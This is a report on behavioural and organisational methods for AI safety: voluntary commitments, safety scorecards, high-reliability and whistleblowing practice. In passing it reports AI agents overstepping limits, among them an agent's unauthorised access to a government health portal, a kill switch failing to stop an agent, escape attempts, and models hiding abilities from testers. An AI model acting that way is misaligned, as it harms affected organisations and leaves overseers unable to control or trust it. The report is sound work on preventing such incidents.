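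Other developers have had trouble with their own thresholds. Gallagher reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework appeared to require, and then called the wording ambiguous. xAI had a clear rule against deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular test. A week after publishing the rule, it released a model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the rule did not cover a coding model. A later model scored 49%. A clear threshold makes a breach easy to see, but it also makes it easy for a developer to improve only as much as it has to.

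In late November 2026, nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* describes a delay of at least six weeks, which the company attributed to caution and not to any incident. Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on its successors during the first 14 days after training. Competition therefore does not rule out every delay by a single company, but six weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause in the old policy. The 14-day promise has an unambiguous trigger, although outsiders cannot see whether Anthropic's researchers keep to it.

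### Eight promises to the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights. The commitments carried no penalty for companies that broke them, and neither did the accord that six companies signed with Donald Trump in September 2026.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company scored a point for each indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them. The whole team settled the rest.

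The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came top with 83.3% and Apple last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure can be right, because the highest score was 66.7%, and the average would be about 21% even if the other five companies had all scored that. The highest average was 92.2%, for labelling AI-generated sound and pictures, but it is inflated because companies that make neither received the points automatically.

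The study measures what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose how scores zero, though it may have good security reasons for saying nothing. The scores can also be too generous. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first promises, describes reward schemes for reporting flaws that met the wording of the commitment but excluded important problems with the models themselves. The study also has no baseline, so its scores can't show how much difference the promises made. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, for instance, but they would surely have advertised that anyway.

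### What published grades did to hospitals

A ranking works through social comparison, people's habit of judging themselves against others like them. In 2007 Wesley Schultz and colleagues told Californian households how their electricity use compared with their neighbours'. Heavy users cut back, but light users started using more unless the message also included a smiling face to show approval. A developer at the top of a safety ranking might relax its safety efforts in the same way.

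Like AI companies, hospitals are organisations with professional staff and a reputation to protect, so they are a better comparison than households. In Wisconsin, an employers' group published quality scores for 24 hospitals. Judith Hibbard, Jean Stockard and Martin Tusler randomly assigned other hospitals in the state to receive their scores privately or not at all. They reported in 2003 that the publicly graded hospitals were making more effort to improve than the others. A follow-up two years later found better results in the area the report covered but no significant change in market share, which suggests that managers were protecting their hospitals' image. The 24 hospitals were not randomly assigned to have their scores published, so they may already have differed from the others.

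New York's experience shows how organisations can game a published grade. Around 1990, the state began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill each hospital's patients were. Edward Hannan and colleagues reported that the adjusted rate fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992, from 4.17% to 2.45%. The unadjusted rate fell by only 21%, from 3.52% to 2.78%. Most of the difference between the two declines arose because hospitals recorded their patients as sicker. Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld found that the share of patients recorded as having chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% to 17.4% in two years. Some of this increase was probably better record-keeping, but a hospital could also improve its grade by exaggerating how ill its patients were.

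Surgeons could also improve their figures by turning away the patients most likely to die. David Dranove and colleagues compared New York and Pennsylvania, which both published such grades, with other states. In 2003 they concluded that the grades had shifted surgery towards healthier patients and that sicker patients had fared worse. On balance, the grades did harm over these first years, even though they gave patients useful information.

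### Four scorecards for AI companies

An AI company could influence most of its grades more easily than a death rate, because the grades depend largely on documents it writes. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, uses the broadest range of evidence. For the July 2026 edition of its index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey of the companies.

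In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored only the text of twelve safety frameworks, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, covers what companies disclose about their main models. The index results cited here come from a Brazilian news article on the 2025 edition, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

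| Scorecard | What it covers | Middle of the range | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Published evidence of keeping the White House commitments | Average 53.3% | Apple, 13.3% | OpenAI, 83.3% |
| Stelling and colleagues | Wording of safety frameworks | Median 18% | Cohere, 8% | Anthropic, 34% |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Policies, testing, governance and disclosure | Median 0.88, a D− | Mistral, 0.33, an F | Anthropic, 2.66, a C+ |
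| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 | Disclosure about main models | Average 40 out of 100 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 | IBM, 95 |

A good score on one scorecard is a poor guide to scores on the others. Anthropic leads two of the scorecards, but Exame puts it in the middle group for transparency, far behind IBM. Stelling and colleagues gave credit for the commitments in a company's framework, which the company may not carry out. They calculated that a company which copied the best commitment from each of its peers would score 54%, three times the median. Companies therefore have much room to improve, but they could also raise their scores a long way just by rewriting their frameworks.

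The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), published before version 3.0, gave Anthropic 2.67 overall and a C+ for its safety framework. In July 2026, after Anthropic had dropped its pledge, the institute gave it 2.66 and a B−. The new roadmap and risk reports may have earned the higher grade, and other companies weakened their pledges as well. Even so, a soft commitment device relies on a broken promise damaging the company's reputation, and dropping the pledge did little to lower Anthropic's score in the most prominent safety ranking.

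### Whether a score has changed what a company does

Nobody appears to have shown that a score made an AI company behave more safely. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public assessment, but they did not test the effect of their own assessment. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the institute's index between December 2025 and July 2026, after publishing a fuller safety framework. But the institute notes that several developers updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States, and a deadline would explain Meta's fuller framework just as well as the index would.

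The best evidence concerns disclosure. The transparency index's average score rose from 37 in the 2023 edition to 58 in the 2024 edition. For the second edition, the researchers asked developers to submit reports about their models, and each developer disclosed, on average, previously unpublished information on about 17 of the 100 indicators. The scoring process almost certainly prompted much of this disclosure, but the higher scores do not show that anyone changed how they trained or tested a model. The average fell to 40 in 2025, but the researchers had changed the criteria and added companies such as xAI, so the drop does not prove that companies became more secretive.

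Reputation may also work through recruitment. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi quotes Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. After a few such conversations, Amodei says, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. Amodei is describing his own strategy, and thezvi points out that recruits may also name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

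The compiler of a scorecard could test its effect directly. There are too few developers for a trial that grades some and leaves out others, but a scorecard with 65 criteria for twelve companies contains 780 scores. The compiler could choose half of them at random, publish those with advice on how to improve, and keep the rest private for a year. If companies improved more on the published half, the publicity would be the likely reason. The result would still cover only what the compiler can see, so at least some of the criteria should concern conduct that an outsider can check, such as whether a company published test results before releasing a model.

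## Error reporting, speaking up and high-reliability practice

Outsiders can score only the conduct they can see, and staff usually notice the early signs of an accident first. An engineer may notice that a monitor failed to stop an agent, or a tester may get a result she cannot explain. Whether they tell anyone depends largely on what they expect to happen if they do. Sociologists and psychologists have studied such situations on aircraft carriers, in hospital wards and in cockpits. Nearly all the evidence comes from those settings, and the evidence from AI companies is so far limited to individual cases.

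### Organisations that seldom fail

A high-reliability organisation runs hazardous technology for long periods with few serious accidents. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues began studying how aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and the electricity grid achieve this. Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld distilled the findings into five attributes in 1999. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarises these attributes and argues that organisations using AI for dangerous work need them too. The examples in the last column of the table are invented.

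| Attribute | What people do | A possible equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Study every near miss, and treat a quiet period as a reason to look harder | Investigate an agent's blocked escape attempt as thoroughly as a successful one |
| Reluctance to simplify | Mix people of different training and hold adversarial reviews | Ask two teams to explain an odd test result separately |
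| Sensitivity to operations | Keep a small group that always knows what the system is doing | Have staff watch large training runs live |
| Commitment to resilience | Practise improvising when something surprising happens | Rehearse stopping a group of agents after the usual control has failed |
| Under-specified structures | Let anyone halt operations, and spread news of anomalies widely | Let any researcher pause a run without asking a manager |

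A story from the carrier *Carl Vinson* shows what such habits require. A seaman reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Commanders diverted the aircraft already in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day, at a formal ceremony on deck, they commended him in front of everyone on board for admitting his mistake, even though it had caused an expensive delay.

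### Perrow's case that some systems will have accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow was much less hopeful. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, he argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in the long run in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody foresaw and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the one before, leaving little time or slack to stop a fault from spreading.

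Extra safeguards don't necessarily help, because they add more parts that can interact. Perrow also thought that complexity and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of management, since complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses. The high-reliability researchers replied that aircraft carrier crews switch between the two, following rank in quiet periods and deferring to whoever knows most when the pace picks up.

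Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found more support for Perrow. In one incident, the warning system itself created the danger. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off sabotage alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the wrong alarm rang, and pilots of nuclear-armed interceptors prepared to take off until an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

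The original research on high-reliability organisations has a selection problem. The researchers chose organisations with good records and looked for habits they had in common, but those habits explain the records only if organisations that failed lacked them. Judged by results alone, the organisations responsible for American nuclear weapons would have counted as highly reliable, because no weapon had ever detonated by accident.

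Suppose 100 plants each have a 10% chance of a disaster in a decade, whatever their staff do, and 80 of them hold daily safety meetings. About 90 plants will have no disaster, and about 72 of those will hold meetings. A researcher who visits only those 90 may credit the meetings, but about eight of the ten plants that had disasters held them too. A few years without a disaster are also weak evidence that an organisation is safe. Even with a 26% chance of disaster every year, an organisation has about a one in 20 chance of avoiding one for ten years. Leading AI developers are too young for their records to show much about their reliability.

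Perrow's argument may be more useful to a developer as design advice than as a prediction. In the Hugging Face break-in, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together, interacting in complex ways and too fast for any human supervisor to follow. A company can loosen the coupling by limiting how many agents share a channel, or by delaying their riskier actions by an hour.

### How a warning sign becomes normal

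On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch, killing seven people. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its boosters, and hot gas had escaped. Engineers had first found damage to an O-ring after a shuttle flight in 1981. They studied it and judged the risk acceptable, and shuttle flights continued. When damage recurred, the fact that earlier flights had survived it became part of the argument for continuing.

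Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She had expected to find managers breaking rules under pressure, but concluded that they had mostly followed the rules while the meaning of "acceptable" shifted. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, called the damage "warnings that something is wrong" and wrote that the absence of a catastrophe so far did not guarantee that the next flight would be safe. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) apply this passage to AI in *Affirmative safety*.

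On the eve of the launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) conclude from the case, in *Unsafe at any AUC*, that people who dissent need protected channels, standing and a real capacity to affect the decision, as well as permission to dissent.

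A behaviour analyst would add that each safe flight reinforced the decision to accept the damage. An AI company could interrupt this process by writing down in advance how many failures it will tolerate. Suppose agents contact a forbidden address in one test run out of 1,000, and reviewers decide to accept that rate. If they record the limit, the reason and an expiry date, somebody must sign a new decision when the rate rises to three in 1,000. Without the record, reviewers may come to treat three as normal.

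### Three things people can do differently

Reporting a near miss, objecting to a launch and passing bad news upward are specific enough to observe and count, whereas "improve the safety culture" is too vague. A company might define a near miss as an event that would have caused harm if one more safeguard had failed, then count how many near misses staff report within two days.

Training people to speak up seems to achieve little by itself. Daniel Raemer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned about 70 practising anaesthetists to take a workshop on challenging colleagues either before or after a simulated operation in which they had reason to object. Those who had already taken the workshop spoke up no more than the others. Appointing an official devil's advocate is also a weak remedy. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which this had limited effects when teammates knew the dissent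 was not sincere.

They rate the premortem more highly. In this meeting, a team assumes that its project has already failed and lists possible reasons. This prompts everyone to voice doubts, and nobody looks disloyal for doing so. But a doubt changes a launch only if managers have agreed beforehand how they will respond to it. Large internet companies already have such an agreement for the reliability of their services, called an error budget. If a company promises that a service will work 99.9% of the time, the service may fail for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up those minutes, the team delays new features. Leaders can often override the delay, but they have to accept an inquiry afterwards, which discourages them from doing so.

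An AI developer could agree that a written objection from any two testers delays a launch by three days, and that an executive who overrides the objection must explain why to the board. The comparison with error budgets is limited because they accept some failure, which is sensible when the result is a slow website but not when a model could help somebody make a weapon.

Bad news can be lost at each step on its way up an organisation. Frances Milliken and colleagues (2003) interviewed 40 employees in several industries, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise a concern with their bosses. If four people in turn each pass on 80% of the worrying results they receive, about 41% reach the board (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

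Managers sometimes react to bad news by changing the measure that produced it. Kroll and colleagues report that an internal test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that its bonds would lose value if interest rates rose. In response, the bank changed the assumptions in its risk model. It collapsed about two and a half years later.

Staff objections are less likely to be lost or reworded on their way up if employees have a route around the hierarchy. Employees of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can file a formal "differing professional opinion" on a safety decision. A panel of people who took no part in the decision reviews the opinion, and the employee can propose candidates for one of the panel's seats. An AI company could copy this procedure and count how many serious objections reach the board in the objector's own words.

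### Aviation's bargain with pilots

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain ridge on its way into Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about the warning.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited pilots to report such events, but few wanted to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA took over as a neutral go-between, and it has since received around two million reports. Its analysts read each report, phone the pilot if they need more detail, remove the names and warn the industry about urgent hazards. NASA date-stamps the part of the form that identifies the pilot and returns it to her, so she can prove that she reported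 even though NASA hasn't kept her name.

The stamped slip gives the pilot limited immunity. The FAA can still record a violation it discovers by other means, but it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must also have had no other proven violation in the past five years and have sent the report within ten days. These terms give pilots a strong reason to report honest mistakes without protecting reckless conduct, whereas a bonus for having no incidents rewards people for not reporting them.

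A similar body for AI would take reports from staff at every developer and be separate from both the companies and their regulator. Confidentiality would be harder to protect than in aviation, because thousands of pilots fly into a busy airport but perhaps only three people saw a particular training run. Any useful description might identify them and reveal a trade secret. Except in an emergency, the analysts might have to wait for similar reports from two companies before publishing a warning.

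### Why more reports can be good news

In a 1996 study, Amy Edmondson expected well-led hospital teams to make fewer medication errors. She surveyed eight nursing teams about their leadership and working relations, then compared their answers with the errors investigators had found from patients' charts and staff reports. The better-led teams had more recorded errors. A second researcher, who knew neither the error counts nor the survey results, spent time with the teams and found large differences in how openly nurses talked about mistakes. Nurses in some units expected blame, while those in others discussed errors as a normal part of complicated work.

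Edmondson concluded that the better teams were probably recording a larger share of their errors rather than making more. She could not prove this because she had only eight teams and no count of concealed errors. Error figures can mislead when teams differ in how much they record.

| | Errors made | Share reported | Errors in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team that fears blame | 40 | 30% | 12 |
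| Team that talks openly | 20 | 90% | 18 |

A manager who rewarded the team with the lower number in the last column would be rewarding the more dangerous team. Some evidence for high-reliability practice is ambiguous in the same way. Timothy Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007) studied 78 hospital units and found that those with more of its habits later reported fewer medication errors, especially where nurses trusted their manager. Fewer reports might mean safer care, but Edmondson's result suggests they might also mean that staff reported fewer of the errors they made, so another measure would be useful.

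After Denmark introduced confidential, non-punitive reporting for aviation in 2001, reports from its air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900, an increase too large to reflect a change in danger. Allen Hutchinson and colleagues (2009) found that English hospitals with more incident reports also had staff who rated the reporting culture more highly, but saw no clear link with death rates. More reports give an organisation more to learn from, but it still has to act on them.

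An AI company can distinguish better reporting from worse safety by counting staff reports of near misses separately from serious incidents detected by automatic monitors and outside testers. If the reports double but serious incidents do not rise, staff have probably become more willing to speak up. If serious incidents rise too, the company has a problem with its systems.

### Can an outsider inspect a culture?

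After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dutch central bank hired organisational psychologists to examine how the boards of banks and insurers make decisions. They read minutes, survey and interview staff, and sit in on board meetings, where they record who speaks, who interrupts and whether anybody challenges the chief executive. They compare these sources, present their findings to the board and can ask for changes. The central bank has described finding dominant leaders and boards that agreed too easily, but it does not appear to have published a controlled comparison of whether the institutions it examined became safer. Directors may also argue more freely when a psychologist is watching.

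The OECD's *Behavioural Insights and Organisations* (2020) reports experiments on elements of safety culture with energy regulators in Canada, Ireland, Mexico and Oman. The project's main contribution was to apply behavioural methods to organisations as well as individual citizens. The experiments were too small to show whether large energy accidents became less frequent, because such accidents are so rare.

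Nuclear power provides better evidence that culture can be measured. Stephanie Morrow and colleagues (2014) surveyed staff at 63 American nuclear sites, nearly every site in the country, and found that those with better culture scores tended to perform better on several safety measures in the same year. The link with later performance was weaker, and a correlation does not show which came first. Even so, a staff survey measures conduct much more directly than a score for what a company promises about risk culture in its safety framework.

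Drawing on the sociologist Susan Silbey, Kroll and colleagues warn against treating culture like an operating system that engineers can install. In their view, culture grows out of an organisation's history and distribution of power. It affects which safety actions people regard as legitimate, but cannot carry them out. A company that adopts premortems or blameless reviews as ready-made solutions may be worse off, because its managers will think they have dealt with the problem.

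The warning is right about culture as a whole, but it doesn't rule out changing particular consequences and measuring the results. Danish lawmakers removed a penalty for reporting, and air traffic controllers reported far more. Kroll and colleagues favour protected reporting and the error budget, so they mainly object to companies expecting such practices to work without authority behind them. A developer can answer much of the objection by counting the changes managers make in response to reports, as well as the reports themselves. If staff file 100 reports in a quarter and managers change something in response to four, the scheme may be useless despite its popularity.

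### Robinson's resignation from OpenAI

In October 2026 David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic*. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he had spent three and a half years there, helped to draft its safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. He criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems emerge, and wanted safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation.

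Robinson blamed a culture of confidence for this approach. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as saying that it begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He called for AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields. He also called for new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is looking, and wanted this done before anyone builds much more capable models. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that his examples included the Hugging Face attack and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

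OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It had done both in the preceding months. But several of the pauses came after an incident, so they are also consistent with Robinson's complaint that the company reacts to failures.

Robinson's comparison with aviation needs qualifying, because airlines became safe partly by studying thousands of small mistakes and many crashes, which they could do only because no single crash threatened everyone. Nuclear power was also Perrow's leading example of a technology in which accidents are unavoidable. The case for stricter safeguards therefore depends on whether an AI company would have time to learn from its first serious failure. Robinson thinks it would not if that failure were an irreversible loss of control.

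### Three dismissals and two accounts

Shortly before Robinson left, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account. In September, security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones, suspecting that they had leaked details of model designs to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI fired them a week later. All three deny sharing confidential information, and the outside researcher denies passing any to reporters.

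The safety researchers OpenAI fired had been arguing that companies should keep their models' written reasoning visible to human monitors. Korbak had also been on the team that worked with METR on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and had complained internally that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI published its defence of the firings on 9 October, and Financial Express reproduces it in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The table also draws on ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

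| Point | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Balesni believes they had put safety above the company's near-term interests | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, and raising concerns had nothing to do with it |
| Contact with outsiders | Korbak says talking to METR was his job; Balesni says he had permission and removed secrets | The breach of trust went beyond what their public letter describes |
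| Disappearing messages on the app Signal | A basic security practice in the industry, according to Korbak | Staff had no approval to use Signal, but this was not the only reason |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove it, opened one message by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not the problem |
| Explanation given | Nothing in writing about which information they mishandled | The company generally keeps employment matters private |

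An outsider cannot settle this without the evidence from the investigation. In OpenAI's favour, it had tolerated open criticism from the same people. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* quotes a post of 11 September in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" that he could say so. But if a company cannot tell its staff what the offence was, they have to guess which conduct is now dangerous.

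That guess matters whichever account is true. Colleagues saw three outspoken people lose their jobs after working with outside safety groups. Korbak, who is not a neutral witness, says some are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to third parties. In their letter, quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three worry that employees are "unclear on where they stand". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats later asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers.

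OpenAI's board could measure the effect of the dismissals by comparing how many concerns staff raised, and how often they contacted approved assessors, in the months before and after. It could also ask an independent reviewer to examine the evidence for the dismissals. Clearer rules would help most, because engineers could follow them without guessing. When Anthropic gave METR's staff "employee-like access" in the autumn, it told employees to share information with them except in listed categories, such as model architectures.

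### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health statistics portal that is part of the Medicare system. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told Altman that the company had taken "way too long to inform the Government", according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

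Two delays need separate explanations. OpenAI failed to detect what its agent had done for at least a month after the access. It then took 10 to 40 days to tell the Australians, depending on when in August it found out. During the second delay, staff may have been checking the facts, waiting for lawyers or hoping for a better moment, and each reason would need a different remedy.

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. Its definition centres on harms such as death, injury and stolen model weights, so access to a statistics portal would probably fall outside it, but the deadline is a useful comparison. A company could require a two-line warning to the affected organisation within 72 hours of the first credible sign, even if many facts are missing. An early warning that turns out to be wrong is embarrassing, so managers would have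 to respond to it as the carrier's officers responded to the lost tool, or staff will go back to waiting until they are certain.

### Protection and rewards for whistleblowers

Some employees will conclude that nobody inside the company is going to act. Traditional whistleblower laws protect people who report a crime or a breach of regulations, but they are little help when the danger is legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The law offered him little protection, but OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

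SB 53 has narrowed this gap in California since January 2026. It protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing critical safety risks. It covers dangers even when no law has been broken, if the employee reasonably believes they are specific, substantial and potentially catastrophic. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The law covers disclosures to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to outside safety researchers or journalists, and it does not protect contractors.

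Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors and job applicants too, but again applies only to reports of a breach. The United States still has no federal whistleblower law for AI. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a bill that would protect employees and contractors who disclose security vulnerabilities or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September, and it was still pending in November.

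Whistleblowers can be offered rewards as well as protection from retaliation. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the public money recovered, employees exposed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Rewards may not explain the whole gap, because health workers may also have better evidence. Among employees who gave their names, 82% said they had been dismissed, pushed out or moved to different duties.

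Aiyesha Dey and colleagues (2021) found little sign that rewards attract weak claims. Where American courts interpreted the reward law more generously, employees filed more lawsuits, the government investigated them for longer and the settlements were larger. However, in an experiment by Leslie Berger and colleagues (2017), having a reward scheme made people less willing to report a fraud too small to qualify for a reward.

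That result is a problem for AI, because the most serious warnings may lead to no fine. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, but only in cases above $1 million. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is exactly $1 million, so a scheme with the same rules would pay nothing for it. Even a 30% award would be only $300,000, far less than the equity Kokotajlo put at risk. An AI scheme would do better to compensate whistleblowers for what they lose. An independent panel could judge whether a warning was reasonable given the evidence at the time and, if so, pay the whistleblower for forfeited shares whether or not a regulator imposes a fine.

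## The case for and against behavioural methods

Compensating whistleblowers, planting errors in a review queue and assigning auditors at random are all attempts to make AI safer by changing what people do. The general argument for such methods has four premises.

1. Much of the risk from AI passes through human conduct.
2. An organisation can specify that conduct precisely and observe it.
3. Known methods change such conduct, and the evidence for them carries over to AI companies.
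4. Using these methods does not weaken stronger measures, such as laws.

If all four premises are true, a company or regulator that ignores behavioural methods is passing up a fairly cheap improvement in safety. Critics have a serious objection to each. They also argue that some of the methods wrong the employees they are used on, and that competition between companies, rather than bias or habit, drives unsafe choices.

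### How much of the risk passes through people

Nobody has measured what share of AI incidents a person could have prevented, and experience in older industries is a reason to distrust such figures. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, attributed 88% of industrial accidents to workers' unsafe acts. His data came from insurance claims and company records, which relied heavily on the accounts of supervisors, who have reasons to blame workers instead of machines or themselves. Almost every accident involves a human act, so an AI company could easily produce an equally high figure without learning anything from it.

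A more useful question is whether someone could have prevented the harm with what they knew at the time. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, an engineer who tried to reach an outside address would have found the open connection. But if a model hid a dangerous ability from competent testers, better conduct might not have prevented the harm.

A harder objection is that companies are handing the checking to software. Anthropic's classifier stopped far more of the dangerous commands planted among permission requests than human testers did, so a company would probably do better to improve the classifier than to train its users. But people decide what the classifier blocks and when to override it, and Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments. Automation leaves fewer human actions that matter and makes each one more consequential. The premise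 therefore holds mainly for the people who configure, override and act on automatic controls.

### How a measured practice becomes a performance

Logging a failed test is easy to define and count, but judging whether the evidence justifies a launch is much harder to observe. Even a countable practice may change once people know that someone is counting it.

Part of the change is a response to being observed. At a Canadian hospital, Jocelyn Srigley and colleagues (2014) electronically recorded how often staff used soap and sanitiser dispensers. Staff used them about three times as often where they could see an auditor. People can also alter the records. English ambulance services had a target of reaching life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood (2006) describe an inspection which found that about a third of services had "corrected" slower times to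 meet it.

Reinforcement explains how this can happen without any plan to cheat. Suppose engineers write a note on each transcript they read, and a manager starts praising teams for the number of notes. Teams then earn praise for each note whether or not anyone read the transcript, and an engineer can write "nothing unusual" in five seconds. A team that used to read 30 transcripts in 100 and write 30 notes might now read 40 and write 90, which triples the number of notes but increases reading by a third.

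Results on planted faults are harder to fake, because an engineer has to read a transcript to find a strange answer hidden in it. A company should also replace any measure whose results no longer match those of unannounced checks.

Behavioural methods do not make judgement fully observable. An auditor can confirm that a release manager had every required result and answered each objection, but the manager may still have made a bad decision. These methods are therefore more reliable for assessing the steps that lead to a launch decision than for assessing the decision itself.

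### Six developers are too few for an ordinary trial

Estimates of the average effect of a nudge range from moderate to almost zero, so a developer cannot rely on a figure from another field. There are also too few companies to run a trial that compares them.

Suppose six leading developers join a trial of a new reporting method, and researchers choose three at random to use it. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so even if the method does nothing, there is a one in 20 chance of picking the three that would have done best anyway. The trial could therefore reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance only if all three chosen companies did better than all three others and the researchers had ruled out in advance that the method might do harm. Companies also copy one another and hire one another's staff, so the comparison group might soon adopt the method too.

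The work being studied may also change before a trial ends. A researcher who had spent a year studying how to get programmers to read permission requests would have had much less left to study when Anthropic made its classifier the default. Researchers can partly avoid this by studying behaviour likely to outlast any particular tool, such as reporting an anomaly or testing a safeguard before relying on it, and by aiming for results within a few months.

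Evidence from other fields still helps a developer choose what to try. Consequences that quickly follow behaviour influence miners, doctors and shop workers, so they probably influence engineers too. However, AI engineers are unusually well paid, can find other jobs easily and often own shares in their employer, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for them.

### What a developer can test with four teams

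Behaviour analysts have long worked with groups too small for an ordinary randomised trial. In 1968, Donald Baer, Montrose Wolf and Todd Risley described two designs for such groups in the paper that defined applied behaviour analysis.

In a reversal design, the analyst measures a practice, introduces a change, withdraws it and introduces it again. If the practice improves each time the change is introduced and worsens when it is withdrawn, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. A company could test a weekly feedback chart this way, but it should not withdraw a safeguard whose absence could cause serious harm. A reversal also cannot test training, because people keep the skills they have learned after the training is withdrawn.

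A multiple-baseline design tests a change without withdrawing it. The analyst measures several teams from the beginning but introduces the change to each at a different time. The invented figures below show the share of planted faults that four evaluation teams logged the same day, before and after managers began thanking engineers for each report and taking over the rescheduling.

| Team | Change begins | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–8 | Weeks 9–12 | Weeks 13–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
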